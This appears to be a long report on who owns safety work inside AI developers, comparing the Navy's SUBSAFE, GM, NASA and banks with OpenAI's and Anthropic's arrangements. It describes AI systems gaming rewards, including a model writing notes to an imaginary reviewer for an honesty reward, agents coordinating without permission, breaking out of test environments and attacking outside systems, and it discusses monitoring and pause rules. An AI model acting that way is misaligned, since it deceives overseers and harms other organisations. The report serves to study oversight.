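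OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of policy violations. On 9 October, it said that a "thorough investigation" had established that they broke clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

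OpenAI hasn't published the details. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, reported that the accusations included sharing material with an outside AI safety organisation. But OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident in its comments to Fortune. The company may have legitimate reasons for saying so little, since it would have to discuss former employees' conduct and possibly the information it wants to protect. Information about how a model broke into another company's systems could also be dangerous if misused.

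Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they didn't believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about whether OpenAI's Astra model could be monitored, and said the article had undermined their work.

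Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, he tried to follow the company's policies as they stood during an unprecedented investigation. Balesni says he kept his managers informed, discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

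Wang's explanation is quite different. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. According to the letter, when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls its policies on sensitive information clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation. They could both be right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential material without having decided what its contact person may tell an investigator it has invited in. The instructions Korbak received about METR, and the messages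 he sent, would do much to settle the question in his case. Balesni's case depends on what his managers had approved, and Wang's depends on her requests to IT and the record of which emails she opened.

Korbak's position partly resembles that of the distrusted broker. METR needed enough information from him to investigate, and OpenAI needed him not to reveal too much. But the distrust he describes came from his employer, and nothing public suggests that METR also distrusted him. Wang's account of her dismissal doesn't involve brokerage.

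Neither account contains evidence that any of the three profited from keeping people apart. If OpenAI did object to material reaching an outside organisation, the complaint would be almost the opposite, that they connected people too freely. A company risks little when someone connects two of its teams, but it can lose control over its information when someone connects its staff to outsiders. The same conduct could therefore look like cooperation to the outsiders and a breach of trust to the employer. Kwon and colleagues describe a similar conflict between companies. Firms in brokers' positions in regional business clusters were less likely to contribute to shared local institutions, because they worried about leaking proprietary information.

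The researchers also say that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If true, this would be a serious loss, because a company can't easily appoint someone to notice an odd result and mention it to the right outsider. So far, no one has independently measured whether OpenAI's staff have become more cautious. The letter also expressed concern that the company might use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened, and OpenAI included METR among its embedded assessors in November.

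### What makes brokers more likely to close a gap

There is very little direct evidence that brokers inside AI developers profit from gaps. The interview studies of ethics staff mostly describe people who struggled to get anyone's attention rather than people who controlled a valuable link. But few people who withhold information for their own benefit would admit it in an interview. A record of where warnings stopped would be better evidence. If several stopped with the same person, who then gained from the delay, that would be worth investigating, though the person might simply have been overworked.

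Without such evidence, developers can still make closing a gap the easier choice. The results from the consumer products company suggest starting with rewards. Once the hospital and the researcher are working together, the outcome no longer shows that the product manager introduced them, and her own manager may credit only the researcher. Her performance reviewers could ask whom she had connected and what those people went on to finish. Counting introductions alone would encourage her to arrange calls that nobody needs.

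It also helps if the broker is neutral between the teams. A product manager with a launch to protect may play down the four false claims, while a safety researcher has a reason to make them sound alarming. Both may care whether the model tells the truth, but the release committee will find it easier to believe someone who doesn't gain from its decision. If there is no such person, the committee could hear from both the manager and the researcher.

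Brokers also need to know, before something goes wrong, what they may share. For a contact person like Korbak, a page could cover most of this: what they can tell the outside organisation without asking, what needs approval, who approves it and how quickly. Korbak and colleagues ask for clear rules of this kind in their letter. The company would benefit too, because it could point to the rule if an employee broke it, and other staff would know they were safe if they followed it.

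Some gaps should stay open. The hospital can't give every researcher its patients' charts, and an outside evaluator who became part of the developer's team would be less able to judge it. These gaps need translating brokers, preferably at least two, so that the two sides can still communicate when one broker is absent and can check one broker's account against another's.

Finally, a broker needs somebody to hand the task to. Whoever assigns an owner to check the next version of the model should also agree on a date when the product manager can stop coordinating. Otherwise, a conscientious product manager may keep relaying messages for months because she expects the work to stop without her, and to others she will look much like someone protecting her position.

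## How other industries have kept accountability across teams

A broker can hand a task to an owner, but the owner may later neglect it, change jobs or run out of time for it. The US Navy's submarine programme has handled this problem unusually well for decades. General Motors, NASA and many banks also had arrangements for shared safety or risk work, but these failed when needed.

### Accountability, ownership and blame

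*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a manager, a court or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a damaged career. The forum may also be able to block the actor's decision.

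Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability because without it the actor is only supplying information. Publishing a safety report makes an AI developer transparent, but by this definition the developer is accountable for the report's contents only if a particular body can question it about them.

The owner of a task does it, while the person accountable for it answers for it. If the developer in the hospital case makes an evaluations engineer the owner of the repeated dose test, but nobody ever asks whether she ran it, she owns the test without being accountable for it. Conversely, an executive might have to answer to the board for every false dose check when nobody has the job of testing for them.

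Blame is a judgement that somebody was at fault, usually made after harm. Accountability also applies when things go well, since a forum can approve of the account it hears. Bovens points out that people who expect to face questions often change their conduct in advance, which is most of the benefit of accountability for safety work.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each person for their own contribution. He considers the last option the fairest, but it is the hardest to apply because people often leave before anyone can see whether their decisions worked.

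An arrangement counts as **sustained** here if it has outlived changes of leadership, budget cuts and long periods without accidents. A new leader may not care about a predecessor's project. Budget cuts show whether the organisation will pay for the work when money is short. Long periods without accidents may be the hardest to survive, because a programme that prevents accidents has no visible results and begins to seem unnecessary.

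### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause. Sullivan (2003) gave a congressional committee the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. At least one pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the system that should have emptied the ballast tanks to bring the submarine up.

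Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that this wouldn't delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. Like the engineer with the six logs, the inspectors had a worrying sample and little time to follow it up.

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. Its purpose is to keep water out of the submarine, and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. This narrow scope lets the Navy list every part that SUBSAFE covers, but the Navy must depend on those other programmes for everything else.

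### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups at the Navy's engineering headquarters. Programme managers build and maintain the submarines and are responsible for cost and schedule. Technical authorities are named experts, each with formal power over a particular subject. They set the standards, decide whether to allow exceptions, and answer for those decisions. A safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does work under it.

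Before a submarine can begin sea trials, the programme manager has to give a senior certifying official evidence that it is safe. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must attend and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until a problem is resolved. A second review follows the trials.

The groups were less separate than this suggests. When Sullivan testified, the safety office and the engineers who represented the technical authority worked in the same directorate, and the head of that directorate certified submarines after major maintenance. Sullivan's own office, which was outside the directorate, had the final say over technical requirements.

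This separation is expensive because the Navy has to employ three groups of people who understand the same submarine, and a disagreement between them can keep the submarine in the shipyard.

The Navy won't certify a submarine without what it calls objective quality evidence, meaning records such as weld forms and test results, signed by the person who did the work. This rule applies "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. The requirement adds paperwork, and presumably some good work has to be repeated because a form is missing.

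Repairs must also preserve a system's certification. Anyone who opens up a certified system must record what they did, and the people who authorise, perform and certify the work all sign for it. Critical parts also need regular inspections. A similar rule would have helped in the hospital case, because each new version of the model would have counted as uncertified, and couldn't have been released, until somebody repeated the dose test. This would have been true even if the rule didn't assign the test to anyone. The drawback is slower maintenance, or in the developer's case, slower releases.

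The Navy conducts two kinds of audit. In one, auditors examine the records and a sample of the equipment on a particular submarine. In the other, they examine an organisation's procedures and watch its work in progress. This second kind covers contractors, shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters. Audits take up the time of skilled people who could otherwise be building or repairing submarines.

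Staff also attend annual training about the Thresher, where they hear a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The training costs little and gives people who weren't alive in 1963 a reason to take the forms seriously.

### Forty years of SUBSAFE

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified in October 2003, but it lost only one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion wasn't SUBSAFE-certified, and the evidence suggests that the programme wouldn't have prevented the loss. The difference is too large to be luck, though SUBSAFE doesn't account for all of it, because submarines also improved in other ways during those decades.

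The programme clearly survived changes of leadership, since it lasted through several generations of officers. It came closer to failing during a long quiet period. In 1984, after two decades without losing a certified submarine, the Navy ordered a thorough evaluation. Audits and a series of incidents then revealed problems, and a group of senior experts found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had started to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements.

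The Navy set up the independent safety office, one of the three separate authorities, in 1985, 22 years after the loss of the Thresher, because the earlier arrangement had weakened. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency, but the Navy had already begun its review. It found the programme's decline without losing a submarine first, which is probably the best evidence that SUBSAFE was sustained.

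SUBSAFE had survived budget cuts as of 2003, but Sullivan, who was in charge of its technical requirements, told Congress that he was still worried about having enough people to support and check the work. Facing cuts and an ageing workforce, the Navy's engineering headquarters had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998, for a net gain of only 300.

Sullivan had an interest in presenting the programme well, although he volunteered both the complacency and the staffing problem. NASA (2002) also studied SUBSAFE and listed independent compliance checks and sparing use of exceptions among the programme's main strengths. But NASA learned most of what it knew about SUBSAFE from Navy briefings, so its assessment is only partly independent.

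### General Motors and the ignition switch

At General Motors (GM), committees handled problems that affected several parts of a car. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and some other small cars turned too easily, so a bump or a heavy key ring could cut the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company had taken more than a decade to recall the cars.

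In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), Valukas told the Senate that a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's specification. Other people at GM knew that the airbags would fail when the engine cut out, but the engineers who investigated the stalling in 2004 and 2005 didn't. They therefore treated the fault as an inconvenience to customers and debated which repairs were worth the money.

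*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes one of the committees that considered the problem with the switch. Its members came from across the vehicle's systems so that they could recognise when a fault in one affected another. A presentation to this committee on 1 March 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

GM's cost rules made matters worse. According to passages of the report reproduced in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016), engineers rejected several repairs because there was "no acceptable business case". Anyone who wanted a change that affected other vehicles also became responsible for the extra cost in those vehicles, so the company was in effect charging people for taking on a shared problem.

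The fault then outlasted one investigation after another:

- In 2006, the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number. Investigators spent years wondering why newer cars had so much less trouble.
- In 2007, GM staff noticed that airbags weren't deploying in Cobalt crashes. People outside the company connected this with the switch the same year.
- In 2011, GM's outside lawyers warned that it might have to pay punitive damages for its inaction.
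- In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took two switches apart and compared them. GM still needed another ten months to begin the recall, in February 2014.

IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) put the toll at 124 deaths or more, and 275 serious injuries.

GM employees called pointing at somebody else the "GM salute". The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes the report's explanation that "because a committee was 'responsible,' no single person bore responsibility". The committees also rarely kept minutes, according to a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2014), so investigators often couldn't tell who had been present or what they had considered. This goes beyond diffusion of responsibility, because even a forum determined to hold someone accountable would have had nobody to question.

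In May 2004, GM's head of quality for North America told employees to report any defect they couldn't stop to someone who could. But GM also trained engineers to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous" in writing, and some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers didn't want a written record.

Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate trade-off between safety and cost, but others were less convinced. In its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, accused him of leaving out material showing that top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. At a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, published as *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), Representative Diana DeGette complained that Valukas's report held no senior leader responsible.

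If the Center is right, GM tolerated the gap from early on. Either way, the later years look more like toleration, since GM did little after its own lawyers warned it in 2011. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in 2015 that GM had admitted failing to disclose the defect to its regulator and misleading consumers. GM paid $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. It had already forced out 15 employees and disciplined five, but about a decade too late to get the switch fixed.

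### NASA's technical authority

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to accept these strikes without a sound engineering reason. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff, who were supposed to provide checks and balances, had failed to speak up.

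NASA had been studying SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, since August 2002, so it already knew how the Navy handled safety when Columbia launched from the Kennedy Space Center on 16 January 2003. Forty Navy staff were at the center from 13 to 17 January to learn how NASA checked the shuttle's safety.

The board recommended an independent technical authority with powers much like those of the Navy's experts. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Graham Warwick reported for Flightglobal.

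The power to decide what counts as an anomaly may matter most. When the shuttle programme had this power, it could relabel a warning as a routine maintenance issue. GM's engineers did something similar when they called stalling an inconvenience.

In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that the changes it recommended would be "internally resisted". NASA did set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer in early 2005, with named experts as in the Navy's model. About a year later, it replaced that design with one that split the authority among engineering, safety and medical specialists and worked largely through NASA's field centres. The specialists had funding independent of the projects they oversaw, and people who disagreed with a decision could appeal to higher levels.

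The role still exists, though not in its first form, after the end of the shuttle program and several changes of NASA head. It is harder to say whether it has worked. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but it had lost only two in its first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three even if NASA had changed nothing. The flight record therefore isn't enough to show whether the role made a difference, whereas the 40 years of submarine records nearly are.

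NASA has also moved away from the Navy's approach, with guidance that aims to reduce the agency's reliance on compliance with prescribed technical requirements (NASA, 2025). This suits new and varied spacecraft designs better than a fixed rulebook would, but it requires more judgement, which is harder for an outsider to check than a signed test form.

### The three lines of defence

Many banks organise risk management in **three lines of defence**. Traders and lenders are the first line and own the risks they take. Risk managers and compliance staff are the second. They set limits, and they monitor and challenge the first line. Internal auditors are the third. They check whether the other two are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

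The attraction of having three lines is that few problems should get past all of them. If, for example, a bank's traders, risk managers and auditors each missed 10 per cent of serious problems and worked independently, only one problem in 1,000 would get past all three. But if the risk managers rely on the traders' figures, and the auditors check only whether the risk managers followed their procedure, a problem hidden in the traders' figures may get past everyone. The bank would then miss up to one problem in ten.

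Critics argue that this often happens because each line relies on the others. Traders may take a risk assuming that somebody would have stopped them if it were too large, while risk managers assume that the traders know their own business. In 2013, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities had blurred and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money.

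JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses of 2012, which exceeded $6 billion, fit the complaint about status. A US Senate investigation found that the trading unit had breached its risk limits more than 300 times in four months. The second line's measurements produced warnings, but nobody used them to make the traders cut their positions in time.

Since 2016, Britain has required banks to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators can act against a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. This requirement adds to the three lines by giving regulators a particular person to question when all three fail.

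### Where the arrangements differ

SUBSAFE is the only clear success among these cases, so anything it has that the others lacked is at best a possible explanation for its success. The other cases show more clearly which measures are not enough by themselves. GM had a committee with members from every relevant system, a senior manager who told people to report defects, and an official commitment to safety. NASA had a safety organisation, and banks had three layers of control.

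| Arrangement | What happened if nobody acted on a warning | Who could make the work stop |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | The submarine didn't get its certificate | The programme manager, the technical authority or the safety office |
| GM's committees | GM kept selling the cars | Unclear, even to investigators |
| The shuttle before 2003 | Foam became an accepted risk | Mainly managers who also had a schedule to keep |
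| Banks' three lines | The position stayed on the books | Risk managers on paper, but often not in practice |

The middle column probably matters most. A rule that stops work by default gives the unowned task to whoever is in the greatest hurry. Under SUBSAFE, missing evidence holds up the submarine, so the programme manager, who most wants it to sail, has to find the evidence. At GM, somebody had to win an argument before anything changed, and the cars stayed on sale in the meantime.

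SUBSAFE also combines named decision-makers with people who can check them. GM had each at different times without the other. One engineer approved the substandard switch, and nobody who later investigated the Cobalt knew about it until 2013. The committees had plenty of people to review decisions but nobody identifiable who had made them. Naming an owner would have fixed the committees' problem, but it would not have given anyone a way to check the engineer.

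Signed records help with both, because a later investigator can see who decided and what they knew. But records can also hide problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where uncomfortable safety issues persisted despite formal compliance. SUBSAFE's auditors reduce this danger by inspecting equipment and watching people work, in addition to reading forms.

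### How far the comparison goes

Four cases are a small sample, and all of them are well known because of how they ended. Someone who starts with a disaster will usually find a committee that failed to act, but some car makers may have had equally confused committees and no fatal defect. Programmes as strict as SUBSAFE may also have failed or been abolished. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue more generally that research on organisations with very few accidents is of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

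A submarine's hull is also a more stable subject for an audit than an AI model. SUBSAFE's requirements changed 37 times in their first 11 years, but seawater at a given depth always exerts the same pressure, so engineers can test a weld against it. A developer has no such fixed standard for whether a model is honest about its dose checks, and may replace the model before a Navy-style audit could finish.

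Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Kierans and colleagues describe one group who would transfer the controls of safety-critical industries to AI with small adjustments. Another group has found that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices reveal problems in machine learning, but must be combined with continuous monitoring after release. Kierans and colleagues prefer to match each method to a type of harm. On that view, SUBSAFE is a better guide to checking whether a test machine is offline, which has a definite answer, than to judging whether a chatbot flatters people too much.

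Perhaps the largest difference is the customer's power. The Navy pays for its submarines, writes the requirements and decides whether they may sail, so a shipyard can't look for a less demanding customer. A hospital that buys access to a model has far less influence over the developer. A regulator can provide some of that influence. In the United States, the eCFR's *System safety program* already requires companies that launch rockets to have a safety organisation with clearly defined authority to approve public safety decisions. A developer that adopts such a rule voluntarily can drop it, most easily when money is short and nothing has gone wrong recently.

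## Arrangements AI developers have tried

Most of the arrangements AI developers use for shared safety work are less than three years old, and several date from the autumn of 2026. Few are old enough to have survived changes of leadership, budget cuts and long quiet periods, as the Navy's submarine programme did. But several have already failed at least once, and those failures show where they are weak.

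### The case for one named owner

The simplest remedy for an unowned task is to give it to one person. If a particular engineer has to repeat the dose test on the version customers will get, she can't assume that a colleague is doing it, and anyone who wonders whether it happened knows whom to ask. The argument has three premises:

1. Somebody knows about the task before it is needed.
2. The owner has the authority and the time to do it.
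3. Somebody else checks that the owner did it.

Each of these arrangements has failed in practice. In early April 2026, nobody at OpenAI could have assigned the job of reading messages that agents leave each other in a package store, because no agent is known to have left one by then. Anthropic's reviewers were responsible for checking training tasks but couldn't keep up with them. The General Motors engineer who approved the weak ignition switch had all the authority he needed, and for years nobody checked what he had approved.

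The first premise is the hardest to satisfy, but a developer can partly meet it by naming someone to receive whatever fits nobody else's job. In the hospital case, the engineer could have sent her six logs to this person, who would have had, say, two days to find an owner for them. This arrangement would stop working if 200 such messages arrived every week, or if engineers didn't think their odd results were worth sending.

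The closest thing to an experiment on naming an owner is a study of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, they traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and they ignored or deflected problems more often. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification.

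The study offers some evidence about people, because the agents behaved rather like Darley and Latané's students in their separate rooms, and because researchers can run the same team with and without a safety lead, which companies hardly ever do with their staff. But the comparison leaves out most of what makes ownership difficult at work. An AI agent has no launch bonus and no manager who wants it to do something else, and it doesn't change jobs after five months. The study supports the idea that naming somebody makes others less likely to leave a problem unaddressed, but it can't show whether a human safety lead would have the standing to delay a release. The written specification also helped, even though it didn't make one agent the safety lead, so perhaps part of the benefit comes from everyone knowing what to look for.

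### What companies have put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published safety policies of 12 developers in December 2025. The table shows its results for the arrangements most relevant to ownership. G42 is a developer in Abu Dhabi, Naver is South Korean, and Magic is an American company that builds coding models.

| Arrangement | Highest score | Other companies |
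|---|---|---|
| Named owners of risks | Microsoft, 75% | NVIDIA and Anthropic 50%, the other nine 25% or less |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Three at 25%, eight at 0% |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, nine at 0% |
| A central team that coordinates all risk work | NVIDIA, 50% | Naver 25%, Magic 10%, nine at 0% |
| Internal audit of risk management | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 0% |
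| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model | Six companies, 75% | Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% |

The companies were much clearer about who decides on a release than about who is responsible for the risks before then. In the hospital case, the deputy would have a well-defined role, but anyone who might bring the deputy the six logs would not. Most of the companies also scored near zero on looking for risks they hadn't already listed, which is another instance of the first premise.

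These scores measure what a policy promises, so a company with conscientious owners but a vague policy would score badly, and one with a good policy that everybody ignores would score well. Some of the policies may have changed since they were scored.

Anthropic scored highly for having a risk officer, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this officer owned the risks or checked the people who did. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about training and release, and also oversees whether the company is carrying out its safety policy and giving the work enough resources. If one person both owns the risks and checks how they are handled, the third premise isn't met. The post survived a change of holder in 2024, but Anthropic has grown quickly ever since, so it is hard to know whether the post would keep its influence when money was short.

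### Committees that advise and committees that approve

OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group, the committee of safety leaders that reviews test results and makes recommendations to the chief executive. Staff give the group one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. Nobody has to persuade a busy executive that the results deserve a meeting, which was a problem for the ethics staff of 2023.

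But the group can only discuss findings that reach it, and a finding outside the tracked dangers, like the false dose checks, would reach it only if somebody wrote it up without being asked. The group also scored just 50 per cent for its ability to challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it.

The group, which OpenAI set up in late 2023, has survived several changes of leadership on the preparedness team. It hasn't faced the other two tests, because OpenAI has been expanding the whole time and 2026 was not a quiet year.

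A committee whose approval is compulsory can still be bypassed. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. According to a June 2024 New York Times report, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had heard that in 2022 Microsoft used an early form of GPT-4 in a test of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. He said that when the board found out, it did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that they had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

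It isn't clear why this happened. The engineers may have thought that a small test in one country didn't count as a release, in which case nobody had the job of deciding which tests needed a review. Or somebody may have known that the rule applied and gone ahead anyway. Either way, the board depended on Microsoft to submit the model for review. Bing could run without the board's approval, unlike a submarine, which can't leave port without its certificate, and Microsoft apparently faced no penalty for doing so. If the account is right, the board failed when one partner was in a hurry, which is when such a board matters most.

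### One central team or specialists in several

OpenAI reorganised its safety work twice in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wired report that the company had placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after about two years in the role, and Saachi Jain became interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader.

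The second change, to the preparedness team, is disputed. Constantin (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI closed the team as part of streamlining before selling shares to the public, though nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says that the team still exists and that its subject leaders report to Jain. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report. Constantin's article went out before anyone had asked OpenAI for comment, a mistake acknowledged in its correction.

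In both accounts, specialists divide the work by subject. The accounts differ only on whether those specialists still form a team, which would matter for a danger that crosses subjects. The attack on Hugging Face involved hacking, but it also involved agents that coordinated without permission and pursued a test score far beyond their task. A cybersecurity lead might have seen an ordinary intrusion, and the self-improvement lead might not have heard about it.

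According to OpenAI, Jain is the person who would put such pieces together. As an executive, she can act on what she notices, which a central team of analysts often can't. But she also has an organisation to run, and a team that spends its days comparing results across subjects would probably notice more. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone who reports to Jain is assigned to make these comparisons and has time to do so.

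The central team lasted less than three years if the Financial Times is right. If OpenAI is right, the team survived, but it had several heads in that time and moved within the organisation. The specialists' new arrangement is only a few months old, but it may prove less fragile. A company can close a central team with one decision, whereas it would have to remove specialists from several teams one at a time.

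### Rules for responding to an alarm

OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident relies less on particular people and more on a procedure. Software reads the models' written reasoning and actions during training and tests. When it finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

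The new rule's speed matters because OpenAI's earlier warnings had waited for weeks, but its change of default matters more. A test now stops unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong, which is how the Navy treats a submarine with missing records. In June, the test continued because the default was to keep going unless somebody decided to stop it.

If it had applied, the rule would have made the advice of 27 June harder to give. The on-call staff had traced the alert to a test, but having a familiar cause didn't make it a false positive. However, the alert came from a network monitoring tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute pause only for its reasoning monitors. The alert would also have had to be rated severe enough to page someone.

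Three teams share the duty to pause, so each could wait for another to do it. OpenAI is working on software that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page, but this would not help if three people all answered and then hesitated. Anthropic has gone further in its internal cybersecurity tests by removing the human decision from the initial response. A program now blocks an action that looks like an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and only then alerts a human.

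False alarms are the most likely reason for staff to gradually stop following such rules. Suppose the monitors cover 50,000 runs a day and wrongly raise a severe alert in one run out of 10,000. Staff would get five false pages every day, some of them at night. After a few months, they would probably become quicker to dismiss alerts, and after a year, somebody would propose raising the alert threshold.

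The rest of OpenAI's plan is less finished. The company has promised to list the behaviours that staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, which the team saw in May. It has also promised rules on response teams and decision rights. These measures would close real gaps, but in August OpenAI described most of this work as still to come, and it hasn't publicly named the teams or the holders of the decision rights.

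OpenAI did make large sacrifices at first. In late August, weeks after an attack that made the news around the world, it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind and had moved staff to security and safety work. The rules will be harder to follow after two years in which every page has been a false alarm.

### Owners for training environments

Anthropic has the best-documented case of a developer giving a shared task to named owners. A model may train in a great many environments, which are practice tasks with their own tools and scoring, and it can learn to cheat if the scoring has a loophole. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

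The people who build environments and the people who check them are different groups, and both had work to do during the month-long freeze on changes in April:

- The environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software.
- The owners of the environments tested and repaired what they had built.
- Anthropic rebuilt its review process and required each repaired environment to pass it before returning to training.

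Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments during the freeze, for problems such as loopholes, broken tasks and faulty settings. The figure is striking because these environments evidently had owners, whom the company could ask to fix them. The owners had been busy producing new environments, and checks had fallen behind. The first premise therefore held, but the other two had weakened. The freeze gave the owners time, and the new review let checkers keep a flawed environment out until somebody repaired it.

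To see how much this mattered, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly. Anthropic thinks its checking probably prevented worse incidents, but the experiment used a higher concentration of flawed environments than ordinary training does, so it can't show how much harm the flaws in the ordinary mix would have done.

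The weak point was the human review of flags. Some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training. They may have done so partly because upholding a flag makes work for a colleague. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissal. It could also have a second reviewer check a random sample of dismissed flags, which would take little effort and show how often the first reviewer was wrong.

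The freeze was a response to a backlog. It was promising but too short to call sustained, and nobody knows yet whether Anthropic would repeat it if the backlog came back during a race to release a model.

After the incidents on Irregular's machines, Anthropic also wrote down who should check an outside test environment. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the machines have no internet connection, unless the test requires one. The organisation should also let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins, and check that the task can be solved. The model should now be told in its prompt not to use the internet, rather than assured that there is none.

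This makes the outside partner responsible for the missing check and sets when it must happen. The published guidance does not specify who at Anthropic confirms that the partner did it. If no one does, each company could again rely on the other to do the check, even though both have read the guidance.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic

Developers have begun letting outsiders work inside their companies, partly because employees who check a task have the same employer as those who own it, and partly because testing a finished model misses so much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff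 respond to worrying behaviour. An evaluator who receives only the model can't check these procedures or discover that logs have gone unread.

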